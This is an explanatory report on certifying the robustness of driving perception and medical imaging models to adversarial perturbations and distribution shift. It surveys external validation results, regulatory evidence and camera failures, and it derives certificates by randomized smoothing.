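# Certifying the Robustness of Driving Perception and Medical AI Models to Adversarial and Covariate Shift

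## What does it mean to certify a model for conditions that change?

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a bound with a stated level of confidence, that a machine-learning model's output or accuracy stays within given limits for every change in a defined set. Research on such certificates grew out of a security problem. In 2013 and 2014, Battista Biggio and colleagues and, separately, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes how researchers then proposed defences that withstood the known attacks but that stronger or better-tuned attacks later weakened. A proof that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer remains valid whatever attack comes next. Researchers have since extended the idea to unintentional changes, such as different lighting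 or a different mix of patients.

A driving perception model marks the pedestrians and traffic signs in each frame from a car's forward camera. A medical model in a hospital takes a chest X-ray or a scanned tissue slide and returns the probability of a disease such as pneumonia or cancer.

Developers build driving perception and medical AI models in much the same way. They collect images, pair each with a correct answer, and split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set, use the validation set to check that the model is not merely memorising the training images, and keep the test set back until the end. If the finished model labels 940 of 1,000 test X-rays correctly, its test accuracy is 94 percent. That figure estimates the model's average accuracy on images from the same patient population, scanner and years as the test set.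 It does not measure accuracy at another hospital. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that test performance often fails to represent performance in the clinic, and that the clinic may be unable to tell because new images arrive without confirmed answers. The figure can overestimate accuracy even at the original hospital, since developers who consult the same test set over many rounds let information from it leak into the model.

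### Four kinds of change

Let X be an image and Y its correct answer. P(X) is the distribution of images in the tested population, or how often each kind of image appears. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the image, such as the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray. Together they fully describe the population, since P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies the changes that medical models face by which of these two factors changes. Let Q denote the same distributions where the model is used. If Q equals P, the model will be as accurate there as it was in testing, apart from sampling error.

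An adversarial perturbation changes a single image x to x + δ, where the size of δ is at most some small number ε. An attacker chooses δ so that the model's answer becomes wrong while the correct answer stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the modified input an "adversarial example" and the act an "evasion attack", and separates both from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. On the road, an attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that the camera model reports a speed limit. In a hospital, someone with access to the image archive might alter the pixels of an X-ray so that the classifier misses a tumour. Brau and colleagues note that such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. The mathematics of defending against them applies whether or not anyone intended harm.

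Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and correct answer stays the same: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). For example, a car company might test its camera model mostly by day and then run the fleet mostly at night, or a hospital might start to X-ray many more elderly patients. Images that were rare in testing then become common. A model that has captured P(Y|X) well can in principle keep working, but Castro and colleagues add that the training images must cover the kinds of images met in use, because nothing guarantees performance on kinds that were absent.

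Under prevalence shift, the frequency of each class changes but its appearance does not, so Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) and Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). This happens when the camera model moves from city streets to motorways, where far fewer frames contain a pedestrian, or when the X-ray classifier goes from summer into a winter with more pneumonia. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health campaigns, demographic change and evolving clinical practice among the causes. Developers also create the shift when they over-represent a rare disease in the training data, which *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes as an even more frequent cause.

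A change in prevalence usually changes P(Y|X). Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of patients without it. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the probability that a patient with the shadow has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), about 47 percent. If one patient in a hundred has pneumonia, that probability falls to 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), about 7 percent. *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem: Q(Y|X) is proportional to P(Y|X) multiplied by Q(Y)/P(Y). The assumptions behind covariate shift and prevalence shift are therefore normally incompatible. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the exception, which is when each image has only one possible answer. P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1, so a change in prevalence cannot alter it.

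Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X), beyond what a change in prevalence alone would cause. A round, red-bordered sign with the number 50 means 50 miles per hour in Britain and 50 kilometres per hour in France. Two hospitals may grade the same tissue slide on different scales and so give it different labels. Castro and colleagues, who call the medical version "annotation shift", see no clear remedy for it unless someone knows how the labels changed; a hospital may have to relabel some of its images.

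Published definitions do not all agree with these. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with P(Y|X) held fixed, whereas the usual definition fixes P(X|Y). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), the consensus of a working group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, counts any change in P(X) as covariate drift, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Many guarantees assume that P(Y|X) has not changed, and a monitoring report of "covariate drift" in this looser sense does not support that assumption.

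Real changes usually involve more than one category of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to outline brain tumours on scans from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then used in a hospital with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The images differ in quality, and the patients differ in age, which affects the size and appearance of their brains and the proportions of the various tumours. An X-ray department that buys a new machine can also face several shifts at once. The pixel values change, so P(X) changes. If the machine is in the emergency department, its patients are probably sicker, so prevalence changes. If the sharper images lead radiologists to mark fainter shadows as disease, the meaning of the labels changes.

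Even the pixel change on its own is hard to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* and Roschewitz and colleagues both classify scanner differences as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and put changes in that measurement in a separate category, "acquisition shift". The separate category is useful because whether P(Y|X) changes depends on where the correct answer comes from. If the correct answer is the outline a radiologist would draw on the image itself, identical images get identical answers and P(Y|X) stays the same. If it comes from a laboratory test on the patient, a grey patch that meant disease on the old scanner may come from healthy lung on the new one, in which case P(Y|X) changes too.

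Several such changes can occur at once in a hospital. *The silent trial* describes a kidney-imaging model whose performance dropped on new patients. These patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks old on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after identical processing. The team suggested all three as possible causes but could not say how much each contributed. Such causes are generally hard to tell apart because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, a change in image characteristics can shift a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Correcting for the wrong one can make the model worse.

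### What a certificate has to state

A model can perform arbitrarily badly if the population it is used on can differ without limit from the one it was tested on, so nobody can certify a model for "changed conditions" in general. The issuer of a robustness certificate must state what property is guaranteed, which changes are covered, how strong the guarantee is, and which inputs or population it applies to.

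The certified property may be that the predicted class stays the same, that average accuracy stays above 90 percent, or that a set of answers contains the correct one at a chosen rate. A stable prediction can still be wrong. If a model labels a patient who has pneumonia "no pneumonia", a certificate that the label is stable still holds, and the model is wrong throughout the certified region. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless even though each of its answers qualifies for a certificate.

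A developer might choose to certify a model against every change to an X-ray that alters each pixel by at most two brightness levels out of 256. Tilting the film by a few degrees alters many pixels by far more than that, so the certificate does not cover tilts, even those that look harmless to a radiologist.

Certificates range in strength from proof to statistical evidence. Cullen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact ones, which bound the model's output for every permitted change, and high-probability ones, which rely on random sampling and leave a small chance that the bound is false. A statistical certificate can contain two percentages that readers often confuse. In "at most 1 percent of frames fail, with 95 percent confidence", the 1 percent is a failure rate on the road, while the 95 percent describes the testing procedure. If engineers repeated the test many times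 with fresh samples, at least 95 percent of the bounds they computed would be true.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate under which the probability of failure stays below a chosen value δ throughout a declared operating domain. The bound does not apply outside that domain, so the system needs a separate mechanism to detect out-of-domain inputs at runtime.

### One input or a whole population

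Most published certificates cover one input at a time. A classifier f is robust at an image x to changes up to size ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. The certified radius is a value of ε for which a method has proved this. The true safe distance may be larger, since proof methods tend to underestimate it.

Researchers summarize these results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. If the X-ray classifier gets 940 of 1,000 films right and 800 of those have a large enough radius, its certified accuracy at ε is 80 percent. This figure accounts for an attacker who slightly alters each film, but it applies only to the tested population and may not hold at a hospital whose films were different to begin with.

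A certificate for a test image also doesn't cover the frame that a car's camera records tomorrow. One option is to compute a new certificate for each image as it arrives, which is practical only with fast methods. Another is to prove robustness for all inputs in advance. This "global" robustness cannot hold near the border between classes, where some neighbouring images must get different answers, so definitions either let the model abstain there or cover only inputs on which it is confident. Global robustness is also much harder to check, because the proof has to compare two arbitrary inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) proposes a faster technique and reports that earlier tools for the confidence-based version could handle at most tens of neurons, while tools for single inputs handle thousands.

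*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies average accuracy instead. It guarantees a minimum accuracy for every population within Wasserstein distance ε of the tested one, where the distance is the smallest average change per image that would turn one population into the other. Because the limit applies to the average, some images may change a great deal if others hardly change. This describes fog that thickens from street to street better than a fixed limit per frame does. It also describes attacks, since an attacker who alters many images in effect produces a shifted population. However, the distance between two image-and-answer pairs is infinite whenever the answers differ, so the guarantee excludes relabelling and any change in prevalence.

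A certified average accuracy does not guarantee a correct prediction for any particular patient. An accuracy floor of 90 percent over 1,000 patients permits 100 errors, and all 100 may fall on patients in a single ward. A certificate for one patient's X-ray applies to that patient, but it does not establish the hospital's error rate.

| Certificate | Property | Changes covered | Strength | Applies to |
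|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius for one X-ray | Predicted class stays the same | Every alteration up to size ε | Proof or high confidence, depending on the method | That X-ray |
| Accuracy floor of Kumar and colleagues | Average accuracy stays above a stated value | Every population within average distance ε, with answers unchanged | Proved bound on the loss; accuracy itself estimated from a sample | The shifted population as a whole |
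| Failure bound of *Bounding the Black Box* | Probability of failure stays below δ | Variation inside the declared operating domain | Statistical | Inputs from that domain |

### Certificates, approvals and systems

Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use "certification" to mean the process of showing that a product conforms to standards, often to the satisfaction of an authority. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that in the car industry a new vehicle model had to conform as a whole before it went on the market, and that the process did not apply to individual pieces of equipment. Regulatory approval is an authority's permission to sell or use a product. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical or statistical result about a model. An authority may consider it as part of the evidence but can approve a vehicle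 or device without one, and a model that has a certificate may never be used in a product.

The model is also only one part of the system that the authority, the driver or the patient relies on. In a car, the camera model passes its detections to software that tracks objects over time, which feeds a planner and then the brakes. A proof that the label "pedestrian" is stable doesn't establish the car's stopping distance. In a hospital, someone sets the threshold above which a probability becomes an alert, and a radiologist decides what to do about the alert. Rotalinti and colleagues count a change of threshold among the causes of drift, and such a change can immediately alter the number of missed cases without changing the model's probabilities or any certificate about them.

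Statistical guarantees for a model are especially hard to extend to the whole system. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that even rare errors cause complications when engineers combine a learned component with conventional software and traditional verification methods. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a certified failure rate of 0.1 percent per frame still allows about 108 failures in that hour. Isolated failures may do no harm, because the tracker retains the pedestrian from the previous frame. But the per-frame bound also permits 30 failures in a row, which would hide the pedestrian for a full second.

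## What changes do these models meet in use, and how much accuracy do they lose?

Researchers usually measure the effect of changed conditions by external validation, which means running a model, unaltered, on data from a hospital, city or sensor that supplied none of its training data. Medical studies mostly report the result as an AUC (or AUROC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can keep a high AUC and still fail in the clinic if the hospital sets the alert threshold badly, because the threshold determines both sensitivity, the share of sick patients who score above it, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who score below it.

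### Medical models at new hospitals

John Zech and colleagues (2018) described an early and much-cited failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new films from those two institutions and 0.815 on films from Indiana University. Part of the gap arose because the network could use a film's institution as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against about 1 percent of the NIH films, and a network could identify a film's institution almost without error. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The shortcut did not help on the Indiana films, which all came from one hospital network. The drop of 0.116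 therefore overstates how much harder those films were, because the shortcut had inflated the 0.931.

Losses of that size still occur. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports that a mammography model and baseline models trained on the same data all performed worse on images from Emory University and the vendor iCAD than on their original data. The AUC for predicting malignancy fell by 0.12 on average. Since every model lost accuracy, differences in the data are a more likely cause than a flaw in one design. All the cases had a confirmed tissue diagnosis, which makes the correct answers reliable but leaves out most women who attend screening, for whom the loss of accuracy could be different.

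*NeuroPlast* (2026), a paper on a new component for image classifiers, includes two external tests. In one, the accuracy of a model trained to recognise pneumonia from X-rays of children in Guangzhou fell from 97.9 to 79.5 percent on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. The model still caught 99.4 percent of the pneumonia cases, but its specificity was only 59.4 percent, so it reported pneumonia in about four of every ten healthy patients. Its AUC was 0.949, so it still ranked patients well, but its threshold was wrong for the new data.

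The 79.5 percent accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. The reported figures are consistent only if about half of the test films showed pneumonia. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only one patient in ten had pneumonia, accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.994 + 0.9 × 0.594, or about 63 percent, and only about one alarm in five would be correct. A prevalence shift alone can thus lower accuracy by another 16 points.

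The other *NeuroPlast* model, trained on images from Vienna, classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions. On images from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7 to 65.2 percent, and its sensitivity to melanoma, the most dangerous class, fell from 45.2 to 18.6 percent. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the larger drop in the share of melanomas found.

Some models lose little accuracy on data from other institutions. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) covers five chest X-ray classifiers trained on a collection from a Boston hospital and tested on collections from the NIH and Stanford. AUC was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points below the corresponding internal results, on test sets of more than 25,000 films each. Much of the contrast with the Guangzhou model may be because all three collections come from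 large American institutions, whereas that model was trained on children in China and tested on patients in two other countries.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six models and found that all six performed at least slightly worse on outside data, often with the largest drop in specificity. One of them, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, lost a good deal of specificity on older ones. This change in age is about as close to a plain covariate shift as a hospital study gets, although older patients may also have fractures at a different rate. Six studies are too few to estimate a typical loss.

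Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offered its customers a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Many hospitals were already using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays. Patients, treatment habits and the definition of sepsis may all have differed from those in Epic's development data, so covariate shift and concept shift could both have contributed.

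Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use, according to the news outlet STAT. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in 2024 that Epic's model did about as well as chance when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Orders for tests and drugs reflect that suspicion, so a model that relies on them can score well in a retrospective study without adding to what clinicians already know.

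Training on local data can help, but it may not restore all the lost accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists one sepsis model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 on an outside group with a different mix of patients, and another whose AUC reached about 0.82 at a second site after researchers adapted it there. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of models that detect a tear in the body's main artery, cites one whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered only to 0.74 after local tuning.

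### Multi-site testing and recalls

Most of the models above are research models. For medical products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) counts 1,357 cleared AI devices, 78 percent of them in radiology. For *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries for 130 earlier devices and found that 93 did not report testing at multiple sites. Some manufacturers may have done such tests without reporting them.

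Counting by hand is slow. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that extracts the number of test sites from the same sort of summary. The pipeline agreed with the earlier human readers on whether a device had multi-site testing for 86 percent of the 130 devices, which is good enough for a broad survey but not for judging a single product.

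*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found clinical performance studies of any kind for only half of the devices it examined. The documents for another quarter stated explicitly that no such study had been done. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups. A hospital with unusually old patients will therefore often have no relevant figure, even when the manufacturer ran a study.

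*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people. The study matched every cleared device to the FDA's recall database to see whether devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

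That association does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. A manufacturer that tests little may also be careless in other ways, and recalls cover physical hazards and lost functions as well as wrong diagnoses. The 2026 study also found that manufacturers had formally withdrawn few devices, but this is weak reassurance because a gradual loss of accuracy at one hospital leads to a recall only if somebody measures it.

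### Degraded images and sensor readings

A corruption benchmark isolates one change at a time. Researchers add blur, noise or artificial fog to ordinary test images at a chosen severity and keep the original labels, which produces a covariate shift by construction.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two standard networks on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The smaller network labelled 90.68 percent of the clean images correctly. They estimated that it would be correct 77 percent of the time under random changes in colour saturation, 66 percent under random defocus and 40 percent under random motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but reached only 41 percent under motion blur.

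*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared such corruptions with deliberate attacks on images from the same tissue collection. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. An ordinary network scored 88.55 percent on clean images and 24.89 percent on average under simulated corruptions. Its accuracy fell to practically zero under an optimised attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255. A network trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training, scored 76.08 percent on clean images, 45.78 percent under corruption and at least 57 percent under attack. Choosing between the two by clean test accuracy would therefore have selected the network that was 21 points worse on corrupted images.

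Mouton and colleagues attribute the difference to faint patterns that predict the right answer in the original data but that tiny changes can reverse. To demonstrate this, they altered each training image slightly so that a first network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a pathologist, the whole collection would have looked mislabelled. Yet a second network trained on it reached 59.24 percent accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images, where guessing gives 11 percent. It must have learned from the faint patterns, since nothing else in the images matched the labels. Adversarial training discourages networks from using these patterns, and it also gave the best results under corruption on four of the five datasets, all except the pneumonia X-rays. All the images were only 32 pixels wide and the corruptions were artificial,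 so the losses may differ in size on full-resolution hospital images.

Driving researchers have built similar benchmarks for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) list KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which test detectors on corrupted point clouds, and Robo3D, which adds sensor failures. For their own tests, they simulated rain, snow, two kinds of noise and two changes in point density. Training smaller detectors on a mixture of clean and corrupted scans raised average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, by about 4 points on corrupted scans, which still leaves much of the problem unsolved.

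Carmakers often combine cameras with radar, partly because radar works in darkness, glare and fog. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such combinations withstand a disturbed sensor. They ran five published models, two that locate objects and three that estimate distances, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They disturbed one sensor at a time. For the front camera, they used eight disturbances: three blurs like those from a dirty lens, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an additional lens. For the radar, they used three: wrong distances, false points and missing points.

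The table gives the change in detection precision for the two object detectors and in average error for the three distance estimators, computed from the scores Zhou and colleagues report.

| Model | Measure | Weakest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | 70% of radar points missing | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
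| CRN | Precision | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 251 percent rise in distance error under the weakest blur, but that figure comes from the worst of the three distance estimators. The gap between the sensors, though, is consistent. These models draw most of their information from the camera. The object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then discard radar points that match none of them. This filters out false radar readings, but it probably also prevents the radar from recovering a car that the blurred camera missed.

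None of the disturbances was optimised against a particular model, so a deliberate attacker might do more harm. A dirty or vibrating camera could produce some of them without an attacker. The scores come from recorded frames, so they do not show whether a moving car would have braked. The models also had no special training on blurred images.

### Glare, fog and dust on the road

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is a detailed public record of cameras failing in traffic. Four reported crashes led the agency to begin investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, in October 2024. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it added software that was supposed to detect when the camera images were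 degraded and warn the driver.

By March 2026 the investigators had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

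In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents for review. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), including how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have neither closed the case nor announced a recall.

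Glare and dust count as covariate shift if they are more common on the road than in the test data, but more training images would solve only part of the problem. Where sunlight has washed out the picture, a stopped lorry and an empty lane can produce the same white patch, and no model can distinguish them using that frame alone. The system then needs another source of information, or it has to detect that the image is unusable early enough for the driver to act.

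Some crashes may involve no shift. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA has opened an investigation of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others. Stopped vehicles are common in traffic, and a model can perform poorly even on scenes its developers tested.

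### Deliberate attacks outside research

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, survey the many attacks on the recognition of signs, vehicles and lanes, on lidar, and on the prediction of other road users' paths. Most of the basic methods alter a digital file, and Yan and Yin mark only two of the 50 classical methods in one table as physical attacks. A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and then get past the rest of the car's software.

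In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published sign attacks on the recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not transfer well to others, and overall success was much lower than results on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent every detection as the car approaches. Storage can also make a false sign more effective, because a brief detection error persists.

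There seems to be no confirmed case on the public record of someone outside research using an adversarial perturbation to cause a crash or a misdiagnosis. Protesters in San Francisco did stop driverless taxis in 2023, but they did so by placing traffic cones on the bonnets, which required no knowledge of the model.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. If an altered X-ray leads to a missed tumour, the miss looks like an ordinary error unless the hospital can compare the image with an untouched copy. Crash records are also incomplete. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about crashes with driver assistance engaged. There is strong evidence that attacks are feasible against at least some systems, but almost none that anyone carries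 them out in traffic or in hospitals.

### Separating the causes

External validation can show that a model did worse at a second hospital, but usually not why, because several shifts tend to occur together and patients are not randomly assigned to hospitals. The types of shift in the following table are therefore inferred from each study's design, except where researchers introduced the shift themselves.

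| Case | Probable type of shift | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network in Indiana | Prevalence shift and a change in image appearance | How much of the loss came from the useless shortcut |
| Breast-mass models at Emory and iCAD | Covariate shift, possibly with concept shift | The separate effects of patients and equipment |
| Guangzhou pneumonia model abroad | Covariate shift, probably with prevalence shift | Whether the collections define pneumonia alike |
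| Skin-lesion model in Barcelona | Covariate shift, probably with prevalence shift | Why melanoma suffered most |
| Epic's sepsis model in Michigan | Covariate and concept shift | How Epic's development patients differed |
| Simulated blur, noise and radar errors | Covariate shift by construction | How often such disturbances occur in use |
| FSD in glare and dust | Covariate shift, with information missing from the image | How many miles the cars drive in such conditions |
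| Altered road signs | Adversarial perturbation | Whether anyone does this outside research |

Better-designed comparisons can separate some of these causes. A hospital could scan the same patients on its old and new machines, which holds anatomy and disease fixed, or have one group of radiologists relabel films from both sites. Comparing accuracy within age bands would show whether age explains the loss. Public image collections often lack the information needed for these comparisons. They also don't show how common large losses are, because researchers choose which models and hospitals to write about.

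The nine crashes do not give a failure rate without the distance driven, and human drivers also crash in low sun and fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would allow a rough overall comparison, but comparing crash rates in glare would require the miles driven in glare. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged.

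## How can a prediction be proved stable against every small change to an input?

Testing on altered images covers only the alterations that somebody tried. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the image has 3^150,528 possible versions, far too many to test. Three families of methods can prove something about all of them at once. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the image, then calculates how far the image can change without changing the winner. Bound propagation computes limits on the network's output across all the versions, and Lipschitz methods limit how fast the output can change as the input changes.

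Each method needs a measure of how large a change is. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values here run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so one brightness level is 1/255.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on each one and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to g, not f, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to make its predictions with g.

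For one image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, perhaps 100, and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on a large new batch, perhaps 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A. The batch has to be new, because a class that led the first batch by luck would otherwise carry that luck into the count.
3. Calculate pA, a lower confidence limit on the probability that f answers A on a noisy copy, and pB, an upper limit on the probability of any other class. The simplest choice for pB is 1 − pA.
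4. If pA exceeds pB, return A with the certified radius r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), measured in the ℓ2 norm. Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then r = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, pA reaches 0.99 when the model classifies about 99,100 of the copies as A.

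The formula comes from bounding how much an attacker could change the vote shares by altering the image. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and the noisy copies of an altered image x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The two clouds overlap, so f must give many of the same answers on both. Only f's vote shares are known, so the proof assumes the worst f that fits them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this f assigns class A to everything on one side of a plane at right angles to δ, so that the shift pushes the cloud straight across the plane.

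In that direction the noise is a one-dimensional normal variable. The plane starts Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and a shift of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ reduces that distance by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The share of votes for A is therefore still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By the same argument, the share for any rival is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A keeps its lead as long as the first bound exceeds the second, which holds for every ‖δ‖ below r.

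Researchers have also derived radii from differential privacy and Rényi divergence, but Cullen and colleagues report that this worst-case analysis, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, has performed best. No one can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because a classifier with a flat border can have those probabilities and change its answer at distance r.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the true probability of A were p, all n copies would vote for A with probability pⁿ. The lower limit pA is the value of p at which that probability equals the permitted failure rate. For 100,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.001, pA = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so with pB = 1 − pA no image can receive a radius above about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. The failure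 rate applies to each image separately, so a hospital that certifies 10,000 films should expect up to ten overstated radii.

More noise enlarges the radius if the vote stays the same, but it also hides the disease, which can make the vote closer. At σ = 0.25 the noise typically moves a pixel by 64 brightness levels out of 255, so developers have to train f on noisy images for it to work at all. If doubling σ to 0.5 cut the vote to 80 percent against 20, the radius would shrink from 0.58 to 0.42.

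The ℓ∞ radius implied by a given ℓ2 radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows, although the ℓ2 radius itself does not depend directly on that number. A change of ε to each of d values has ℓ2 size ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For an image of 32 × 32 colour pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.7 brightness levels. For one of 224 × 224, it becomes 0.4 levels, less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p) for any ℓp norm with p above 2. It does not shrink for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 size.

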